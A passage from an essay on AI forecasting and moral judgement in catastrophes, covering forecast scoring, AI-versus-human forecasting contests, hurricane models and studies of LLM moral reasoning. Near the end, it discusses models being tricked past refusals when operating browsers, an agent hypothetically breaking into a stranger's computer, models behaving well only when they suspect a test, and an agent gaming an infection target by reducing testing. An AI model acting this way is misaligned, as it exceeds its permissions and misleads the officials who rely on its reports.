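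Some catastrophes meet these conditions much better than others. Hurricanes obey the same physical laws every year, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. In an epidemic, deaths follow infections by weeks, and people change their behaviour when they hear the forecast. Nuclear crises meet the conditions even less well. Petrov had never seen a real missile attack, and neither had anyone who might have trained him, so he could not have developed reliable intuitions about one.

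A machine can learn from records instead, where they exist. Google DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 5,000 historical storms (*WeatherNext*, 2026), more than any forecaster could follow closely in a lifetime. But training cannot make an irregular process regular, and there are no records of a nuclear exchange to train on. In those cases people and machines both have to reason from general knowledge. Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore do not support the idea that a leader's instincts should prevail in an unprecedented crisis, because the leader has had no similar crises to learn from.

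### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster has to be judged on many forecasts, because one flood, or its absence, can't show whether a 30% forecast was right. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and so on.

Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster can achieve it by repeating the average. The Brier score also rewards telling dangerous days from safe ones. For each forecast, one subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Suppose a river floods on three days out of ten, and three people forecast it:

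| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30% every day | Yes | 0.21 |
| Ben | 60% on five days, including all three floods; 0% on the rest | Yes | 0.12 |
| Cleo | 90% on the same five days; 0% on the rest | No, overconfident | 0.165 |

The three floods add 0.16 each to Ben's score and his two false alarms add 0.36 each, for a total of 1.2 over ten days, or 0.12 a day. Cleo picked out the same dangerous days but was overconfident, so she scores worse than Ben but better than Ada. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

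The Brier score barely separates good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. Suppose a dam has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing each year. Someone who correctly says 0.1% every year will average a score of 0.000999 in the long run, and someone who says the dam can never fail will average 0.001. The second person is dangerously wrong, but their score is worse by only a millionth. A logarithmic score would give a forecast of 0% an infinite penalty, but only once the dam had failed.

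### Experts and superforecasters

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for probabilities in the 1980s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he analysed tens of thousands of forecasts by 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. On average they did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own subject than well-read outsiders. The experts Tetlock called "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, did worse than those he called "foxes", who drew on many ideas and qualified their opinions.

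Tetlock's later work is more encouraging about human forecasters. He and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project called the most accurate 2% or so of its members superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Brief training in probability and working in teams both improved forecasts.

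These results set a low standard for a machine that only has to predict better than the experts who usually advise governments. Beating a practised team of superforecasters is much harder, but few governments have such a team to consult when a crisis begins.

### AI forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has tested AI systems against a team of ten professional forecasters since 2024. Most of the systems, or "bots", are large language models with added programs that search the news, divide a question into parts and combine several estimates. Metaculus picks a team of the ten best bots by their results on other questions, and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. It uses a logarithmic score, on which zero is a tie. A score of −20 means roughly that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer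 2026 Results*, lists every season so far:

| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots made no clear progress for a year, then closed almost the whole gap with the professionals in about another year. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) was still projecting that AI would pass its professionals in mid-2027. The summer difference of 0.26 points is far too small to establish that the professionals were really ahead (*p* = 0.935), but it doesn't establish that the two teams are equal either. In the spring, when Metaculus used 99 questions, the data were compatible with a range from a human lead of about 5 points to an AI lead of about 2. The best individuals are still mostly human, though only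 four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. The best of them came eighth in the summer of 2025. The News International's *British AI startup wins human vs AI competition* (2025) quotes a forecaster who finished just ahead of it and recalled that the best bot had ranked about 300th a year earlier. In September 2026 AI systems took first, second and fifth place. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the questions covered only about the next four months.

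The runner-up was a system from Mantic, a London company. Its chief executive told CNA (*AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting*, 2026) that early in the contest the system had given Abelardo De La Espriella a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, when the consensus was about 30%. He won, so Mantic's forecast earns a Brier score of 0.36 against about 0.49 for the consensus (lower is better). That is a real advantage, but both forecasts made him more likely to lose than to win. AI systems have pulled ahead in this contest through many small gains like this one, not by foreseeing things nobody else had thought of.

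A third comparison is more controversial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relied on a statistical adjustment to compare them with those of newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, so they lacked the teamwork that makes them good. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its own research on teams supports the objection.

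The AI systems may be copying betting market prices rather than making their own forecasts. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The copier line* finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. Market prices pool what many people know about events such as elections, but in a catastrophe such as an unfamiliar epidemic, there may at first be no price to copy.

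Earlier arguments about tacit knowledge implied that machines would be poor at forecasting, because it seems to need a feel for how things usually go. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen used to agree, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he suggests that people often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take too long. Preseen's system can do a week of his research in half an hour, and for one question it read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Contest results support his view for questions a few months ahead, on which the best AI systems are now about as good as the best human teams and very probably better than most of the people who advise ministers.

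### Hurricanes

Hurricane forecasters already use such predictions in real disasters. Traditional models solve equations for the motion and heat of the atmosphere, while AI models learn patterns from past weather and produce a forecast in minutes. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate that season than the center's official forecasts of Atlantic storms' paths up to three days ahead. Michael Lowry's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 the model's lead over the official forecasts had reached as much as 30% at five days. According to Google DeepMind, the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, which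 could give a town an extra day to move its hospital patients.

About three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, DeepMind's model gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would strengthen rapidly. According to Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, the center had never before predicted that a newly formed hurricane would reach Category 5, the strongest class. A year later, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

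People still write the official forecast, and Lowry describes one good reason. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, the AI had the most accurate track overall, but its forecasts shifted from run to run. The center moved its own forecast steadily eastwards. It knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because officials can hardly order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists also check live aircraft and satellite data and decide which models suit a particular storm. Engineers could probably smooth the forecasts and connect more data, but so far people have had to supply the small piece of practical wisdom that a mayor needs a steady forecast.

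Meteorologists have also worried that a system trained on the past would fail when the weather broke records, and earlier tests seemed to confirm this. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, think those tests were unfair because many of the AI models had learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes. They instead compared models that produce a range of possible outcomes, using land temperatures from 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were hotter than anything in the leading physics-based system's range, compared with 9% to 17% for DeepMind's model. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based system level on this measure, but the AI remained better at estimating how likely a record was.

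This is good evidence that AI can predict events more extreme than those in its training data. But a record heatwave obeys the same physics as an ordinary one, whereas a new virus or weapon may not resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. AI also still has difficulty predicting when a hurricane will suddenly strengthen. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to Category 5 in 24 hours. The Conversation's *Why AI has trouble predicting hurricane intensity* (2026) attributes the difficulty to chaos and a lack of detailed three-dimensional data from inside storms.

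### Distant, unprecedented and unasked questions

The contests test forecasts over months, while many decisions about catastrophes depend on forecasts that span decades. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster about a new project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, with a horizon of 2040. The answer may be excellent, but nobody can score it until then, and by that time the forecaster's makers will have replaced the system many times.

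Human experts are in no better position to predict catastrophes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risk of various disasters by 2100. They worked in teams, explained their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others. The median expert gave human extinction a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists put the chance that it would cause extinction at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Months of argument hardly narrowed these gaps.

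Accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions does not show which group to trust about the long-term risks. When the institute checked in 2025, the groups were about equally accurate overall, and there was no clear link between a person's accuracy and their view of those risks. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only about a 2% chance, and the specialists about 9%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. There is therefore no reliable human forecast for 2100 to check a machine's forecast against. A superintelligent AI might well produce better estimates than either group, but it would have no track record at that range to give people a reason to trust it.

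Every contest also depends on someone writing the questions. Britain prepared for influenza and got a coronavirus, so a perfect forecast of the next influenza season would not have helped its ministers in 2020. Mantic's chief executive told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that the most advanced systems can now write questions as well as answer them. A system that generates thousands of questions a day could watch for dangers that no committee has considered. Deciding which questions deserve a minister's attention is closer to what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom, and neither the Brier score nor the Metaculus rankings measure that ability.

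### From a probability to a decision

The simplest rule for acting on a forecast is to take a precaution if the probability of the harm exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose evacuating a town costs 1 unit whether or not a flood comes, and a flood that catches people at home costs 20. If the chance of a flood is *p*, staying has an expected cost of 20*p*, so evacuating is cheaper when *p* is above 5%.

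The ratio depends on people's values, so two mayors who accept the same 10% forecast might make different decisions. One rates the harm of an evacuation at 1, which sets the threshold at 5%, and orders it. The other gives more weight to frightened children, lost wages and patients who may die on the road, rates the harm at 4, which sets the threshold at 20%, and waits. A better forecast would settle their disagreement only if it moved the probability below 5% or above 20%.

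Following the rule can look foolish, because if a calibrated system gives a 5% chance of disaster each time and the mayor always evacuates, about 19 in 20 evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary. Residents may then stop obeying, and the calculation should include that possibility. If the order costs the town as much but prevents only half of the loss, the threshold for evacuating doubles to 10%.

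The rule also assumes that only the average result matters. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with 360 people on standard laboratory tests. In one test, players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, guessed which colour hid a coin, and bet some of their points. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split six to four and much more when they were split nine to one. Two of the models bet about 90% of their points whatever the split, and got the highest scores. Betting heavily maximises the expected total, since the more common colour is always more likely to be right. But someone who bet 90% of their points on a six-to-four split ten times in a row, and won six times as expected, would turn 100 points into less than half a point. Human caution looks wiser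 in a catastrophe, where a society may not get another chance.

A system can also forecast well and then fail to use its forecast. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches. In 24% of bets, an agent went against the outcome that its own reasoning most supported. That can be sensible when the odds are generous, but 68% of the agents would have made more money by matching their bets to their own probabilities. Writing the cost-loss rule as a formula would at least prevent that mistake, much as Meehl's equations prevented a tired psychiatrist from changing the weights.

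When the rule is applied to human extinction, the result can depend heavily on numbers that nobody can check. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk but do a twentieth as much harm as extinction. The threshold for taking it is then 5%, so the experts, who put the risk at 6%, should recommend it, and the superforecasters, who put it at 1%, should not. If extinction counts as 10,000 times worse than the precaution, the threshold falls to 0.01% and both groups should recommend it. Their disagreement about the probability then no longer affects this choice, which depends almost entirely on how much weight people give to humanity's survival.

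## Tests of moral judgement and the conduct of AI systems

Even with a perfect forecast, someone must still weigh one harm against another. Researchers have tested how well AI systems do this, mostly by asking people to rate what the systems write about right and wrong. Fewer have studied how the systems behave when they have a task to finish, and those results are less favourable.

### Moral Turing tests

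The mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if judges could not tell its conversation from a person's. Fifty years later Colin Allen, who now leads the Machine Wisdom Project, and two colleagues adapted the test to morality. Judges might identify a machine because its answers were better than a person's, so they added a comparative version, which a machine passes if judges think its answers are morally at least as good as the human ones.

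In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They used ten short scenarios, including a man robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs and someone wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers asked 68 students on an introductory philosophy course whether each act was wrong and why, and kept the best answer to each question. They used GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults, who resembled the general population in age, gender and ethnicity, compared the answers in pairs without knowing that a machine had written half of them.

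The participants rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the students'. They saw no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The overall effect was statistically large (*r* = 0.64), but this figure measures how consistently participants favoured GPT-4, not by how much. On average, they favoured GPT-4 in only about two more pairs out of ten than they favoured the students. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test. It failed the original one because most participants, once told that a computer had written one answer in each pair, could usually tell which.

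Students on an introductory course are a low standard of comparison. Two other teams compared models with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 of the column's dilemmas, all published after GPT-4's release. The raters in a 2023 pilot were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of 17 academics and clergy. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, they scored GPT-4's advice 0.11 higher than Appiah's (*d* = 0.08), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had to choose between two unlabelled pieces of advice, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. In the main experiment, the 212 people who did not know the sources chose GPT-4's advice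 53.7% of the time. That share fell when the researchers named the sources.

Danica Dillion and her colleagues got a stronger result with a later model, GPT-4o. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 of the column's dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but no more nuanced. In an earlier experiment, 501 American adults slightly preferred the moral explanations of an older model, GPT-3.5, to those of other members of the public. Meincke and colleagues caution that GPT-4o could have learned from some of Appiah's columns, because they may have appeared before its training data ended.

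### Style and persuasion

GPT-4's prose may explain much of its lead over the students. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the man's right to safety and personal autonomy and was perpetuating a cycle of addiction and harm. The reasons are much the same, but GPT-4's version sounds more like an ethics textbook. Its answers were about a quarter longer on average, and 70% of participants mentioned length or word choice when they explained how the two sources differed. A reply published in 2025 is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* similarly suggests that polished language may make models seem more intelligent in these tests.

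Style explains less of the result against Appiah. Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of his replies to imitate, so that raters would compare the advice rather than the style, and the raters still judged its advice about as good as his. Dillion's team found that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive words than Appiah, but this accounted for only part of its higher ratings. Even so, a model that writes like a skilled columnist also gains some of his persuasiveness. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, Christian Terwiesch, one of Meincke's colleagues on the study, said that someone persuasive enough could convince him that their ethical advice was good.

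The deeper difficulty is that nobody has an independent measure of good moral advice. A flood forecast can be compared with what the river does, but Appiah's correspondents never learn whether he was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that a rater who reads quickly might have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to assume that the average judgement of casual raters is more reliable than Appiah's own. If practical wisdom includes seeing what others miss, a wise answer may well seem odd to many readers and get a lower average rating as a result.

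Expert raters might solve this problem, but the tests included few of them. The 11 academics and clergy who compared GPT-4's advice with Appiah's chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. With so few raters, the data are compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 34% to 75%, so such experts might strongly prefer either one.

In an exploratory analysis, people who read both pieces of advice were less likely, for four of the 20 dilemmas, to choose GPT-4's than people who only said which kind of adviser they would prefer. In those cases Appiah told the reader plainly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract. The difference bears on emergencies because a mayor with a failing dam needs a command, and Aristotle held that practical wisdom issues commands. But the four dilemmas were minor, such as whether to move beach gear that someone had left unattended, so they are weak evidence of how a model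 would advise the mayor.

The ratings measure whether people find the advice convincing, which matters in a catastrophe. A persuasive system could save lives by telling residents to leave a dangerous town, but people could die if it wrongly told them to stay. Aharoni and colleagues worry about the second possibility. They doubt that GPT-4 has moral intelligence, and compare it with psychopaths, who can distinguish moral from conventional rules and are said to "know the words but not the music".

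### Answers that change with the wording

A sound judgement about whom to save should not depend on how the options are labelled. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) tested this with dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups. The groups differ in size, age, sex, fitness, social status or species. The researchers changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and tried other trivial changes, such as swapping the order or turning an instruction into a question. The table gives the results for four models released in 2023 and 2024. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their total is a rough measure of its size.

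| Model | Answers that changed with the labels | Same answer under all 16 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 38% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 36% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 20% | 12.6% |

Llama 2 was no more consistent than a coin toss, which would change half the answers. Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in an earlier study that had credited models with moral preferences. Its scenarios put some kinds of victim under one label more often than the other, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to prefer saving larger groups over smaller ones and pets over people.

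Some of this inconsistency is harmless. Oh and Demberg looked separately at pairs of groups that differed in only one respect, and counted how often three versions of the question failed to produce the same answer. Guessing would fail 75% of the time. The largest model failed 70% of the time when the groups differed only in sex, but someone who thinks sex irrelevant could reasonably choose at random. It failed 22% of the time when one group was simply larger, and 16% when the choice was between people and pets. Nearly half of those failures came from a confusing layout that listed Case 2 before Case 1, so the model may have misread the question rather than misjudged it, though a ministry that listed its options that way could still get bad advice.

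Models can also change their answers when the wording stays the same. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers put the trolley problem to GPT-4o 1,000 times, asking whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of several. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, advised against it 30.7% of the time, and otherwise gave no clear answer. Two officials who each asked it once would have about a one-in-four chance of getting opposite advice. o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, was more consistent, favouring the lever 99.2% of the time. But it was less consistent than GPT-4o when the only way to stop the trolley was to push a man off a footbridge. In that case, o1-mini favoured the push in 40% of its replies, opposed it in 19% and refused outright in a third, while GPT-4o advised against it 89% of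 the time.

People also treat the lever and the footbridge differently, although the number of deaths is the same, and *A moral Turing test* found that older models did too. A machine trained on human writing will probably inherit some human biases. It may even exaggerate them, as Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder argue in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They compared several chatbots with representative samples of Americans. The chatbots showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to harm from action. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reversed the question. The biases probably came from the training that turns a general language model into a chatbot, because models without it did not show them in the same way.

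Both biases would be dangerous in an epidemic. If a model is biased towards answering "no", a minister might get that answer whether the question was about closing the schools or keeping them open. An official can partly guard against this by asking the question both ways. That does not help against omission bias, which would favour waiting however the question was worded. Britain's ministers already leaned towards waiting in the autumn of 2020, when they put off a short lockdown that their advisers had recommended, and advice from a model with omission bias would have reinforced that tendency.

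### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

Most test dilemmas leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "save" that make clear what is at stake. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that this spares the model the hardest part of the task, which is noticing the facts that matter morally. They call this ability moral sensitivity. Someone who finds an injured person in the street, for example, has to notice that the injury matters and the weather doesn't. The ability is very close to the perception of particular cases that Aristotle thought practical wisdom required. In an epidemic, the fact that matters might be that one company's care workers travel between several homes, and it might appear on page 60 of a briefing where nobody has marked it as a moral consideration.

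Kilov and colleagues first gave 12 published dilemmas to six models from 2024 and early 2025 and to members of the public. Each had to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information that would help. Then 590 people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task, and several did better. GPT-4o would beat the human answer about 58% of the time at picking out relevant features.

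The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded words and with irrelevant details mixed in, and 586 people judged the results. Three of the models now did significantly worse than the public at finding the features that mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat the human answer only about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash about 45%, and DeepSeek's model about 47%. The other three did about as well as people. Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse at weighing the features. None of the six differed significantly from the humans at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

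The experiment somewhat disadvantaged the models, because the researchers used the best of several human answers but each model's first. It may also have favoured GPT-4o, which had helped to rewrite the scenarios. Professional philosophers scored no better than the public on any of the five tasks. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help people notice what matters, or perhaps lay raters can't recognise good moral analysis. If they can't, the ratings in the moral Turing tests are weaker evidence too.

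Few researchers have tested moral sensitivity. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations published between 2020 and 2025. Only one required a model to extract the morally relevant facts from a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. *Position* (2026) adds that existing tests concentrate on what models value and neglect whether they can work out what those values require in practice. A model might value the welfare of elderly people and still fail to identify them as the people who can't climb to the second floor of an evacuation centre.

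The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on both the experiment and the survey, has since argued that newer models are better than such results suggest. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) re-examined MoReBench, a test for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. In the original test, leading models' essays typically earned between 60% and 75% of the marks. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair, because the philosophers had written lists and the models had written essays. When three leading models wrote lists as well, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. When a larger set of models was tested on 100 of the dilemmas, the points that only the models raised outnumbered those that only the philosophers raised by more than two to one.

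Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' points were too narrowly worded under the test's own rules. Rewording them raised the models' average score from 71% to 89%. This is good evidence that the original test underestimated what the models know.

This result is weaker evidence that AI systems judge well. Llama 3.2, a model with only 3 billion parameters, covered 81% of the philosophers' points in its lists, almost as many as Google's far more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its essays scored much lower. A test that barely separates the two models is probably measuring familiarity with moral ideas, which even small models pick up from their training data. AI systems also did much of the scoring and rewording. A long list is little help to a minister who needs to know which two of its thirty points should decide the matter. Zhu and Lazar accept that models may still fail in messier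 settings. They cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

### Humility on a questionnaire

Johnson and colleagues expect a wise decision-maker to know the limits of their own knowledge, and a language model can easily claim to do so. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) checked whether professed humility goes with better decisions. The study tested 18 physicians and 17 psychologists in Poland and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each clinician and model was given invented case histories of people with conditions such as autism or dyslexia, rated how well each person functioned, and decided whether that person needed constant or long-term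 care. In Poland, official boards make this decision, sometimes in less than ten minutes, and it can determine whether a parent can afford to give up work.

The models scored much higher than the experts on a measure of intellectual humility, averaging 41.4 against 29.0, but their decisions were no more coherent. In both groups, ratings of how well a person functioned were not significantly related to decisions about care. The models' humility scores were also unrelated to how consistently they decided, though this result is weak because there were only seven models and their scores hardly differed. Even so, a high score on a humility questionnaire is no reason to trust a system's decisions.

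The models' one strength was that, like the experts, they were not significantly affected by whether the bad news came at the start of a case history or whether a photograph of an unhappy child was attached.

The more instructive finding is that the models and the physicians interpreted a key phrase differently from the psychologists. Under the rules, the boards must ask whether a person can meet "basic life needs". The models and the physicians took this to mean mainly survival and self-care, while the psychologists also counted communication and social contact, and approved support more often. The same kind of disagreement would arise in a lockdown when a government had to list essential activities. A model that adopted the medical reading without saying so would leave out visits to lonely people, and testing its arithmetic or forecasts would not reveal the omission.

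### Performance and competence

A model can give acceptable moral answers without having arrived at them for good reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in 2026 by Haas, Bridgers and Manzini with colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, is based on this distinction. It defines moral performance as producing appropriate answers, and moral competence as producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham magazine, quotes the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the paper, as saying that talk of AI's "moral expertise" presumes an ability that nobody yet has a test for.

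The paper describes three obstacles to such a test. One, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, is the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data. Models have read the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so a correct answer to the trolley problem is little evidence that they can reason morally. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the danger as imitating the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Imitation may work well enough when cases resemble old ones, but it is least reliable in an unprecedented catastrophe, where there is no good answer to copy.

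Moral multidimensionality means that many considerations bear on each case and their relevance depends on the context, so no fixed list of relevant facts would serve for every case. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when one is planning a surprise party. The day of the week has no bearing on whether a lie is wrong, but it matters a great deal in an evacuation, since on a Monday the children may be at school and their parents at work in another town.

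Moral pluralism is the variation in values between cultures and between areas of life. A model that people use all over the world can't simply adopt one country's customs. The evidence so far suggests that models underrepresent moral disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that they gave similar verdicts where people largely agreed. Where people were divided, the models drew on a narrower set of values and missed much of the variety in human judgement. Catastrophes tend to raise dilemmas that divide people, and advice that reflects only the most common view could leave a government unprepared for other people's objections.

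To detect imitation, Haas and colleagues propose adversarial tests, with new cases designed to mislead a model that is only matching patterns. In one example, artificial insemination creates a family relationship so tangled that a model is unlikely to have seen it discussed. To test how a model handles the many considerations in each case, they would change one detail at a time. If the chance that a dam will fail drops from 15% to 0.1%, a competent system should probably stop recommending evacuation, but it should not change its advice if only the river's name changes. They would also repeat every case with different wording and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. To address pluralism, they suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures, because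 no single test would be enough.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes checking whether a model identifies the same moral features after changes that should not matter. Researchers often use one language model to grade another, but a grader that lacks moral sensitivity can't detect it in the other model. The proposed test avoids this problem and could expose an unreliable model with little effort, but a model that made the same moral mistake every time would pass.

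Haas and colleagues argue that moral competence should matter even to people who care only about outcomes, because it is probably the best evidence that a system will keep giving good answers across a huge number of cases, including untested ones. May does not think that current systems have moral competence, but he accepts that future ones might. He and his colleagues are asking for evidence, whereas Skeet thinks that AI lacks the capacity for moral reasoning.

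### What systems say and what they do

Passing all of these tests would show only that a system answers moral questions well. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that understands morality but pursues something else, and current models already show a milder version of this gap. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. They explain that a language model is not an integrated individual, so its answers to ethical questions need not guide what it does during a task. They see the gap partly as an opportunity, since developers could use the understanding to train better conduct.

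Snoswell and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kumar and colleagues, which found that models trained to refuse harmful requests were easily tricked into carrying them out when operating a web browser. Those models are old, so the finding doesn't show how newer ones behave.

Questions about ethics could easily miss a difference between what a model says is right and what it does. Suppose a government has an AI agent check the security of a hospital's computers, and the agent breaks into a stranger's computer to finish the job. If asked separately whether such a break-in would be harmful, the same model might well say yes. A moral Turing test would record only that answer, and raters would presumably approve of it.

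People also act against their own moral judgements, like the ethicists who condemned eating meat but reported having it for dinner. But a person who does something they consider harmful usually feels some conflict, and colleagues who notice it may step in, as Arkhipov reportedly did on the submarine. A machine may show no sign of conflict, so officials who relied on its answers about ethics might have no warning that it was acting against them.

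Testing conduct directly would help, but the results could be hard to interpret. Suppose a newer model broke into fewer computers than an older one in the same situation, but also remarked more often that it was being tested. It might have behaved well only because it suspected a test, in which case it might behave worse in a real emergency. Or it might have become both better behaved and better at noticing tests. Researchers could not tell which explanation was right from the number of break-ins alone.

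An agent can also cheat by following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, which could do great harm in a catastrophe. An agent told to reduce reported infections could arrange fewer tests, and the minister would see reported cases fall while the epidemic grew. Even an agent that cheated in only 1% of tasks, independently each time, would have about a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. At 5%, the chance would be over 99%. Officials sometimes cheat to meet targets too, so a fair comparison would also have to count how often they cheated on the same tasks.

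## Simulated nuclear and military crises

Nobody can test an AI system in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders in an invented conflict. Unlike a questionnaire about ethics, a wargame gives a model a goal and shows what it does to pursue it. But the game's designers have to write the rules, which may reward actions that would be disastrous in reality.

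### The first games

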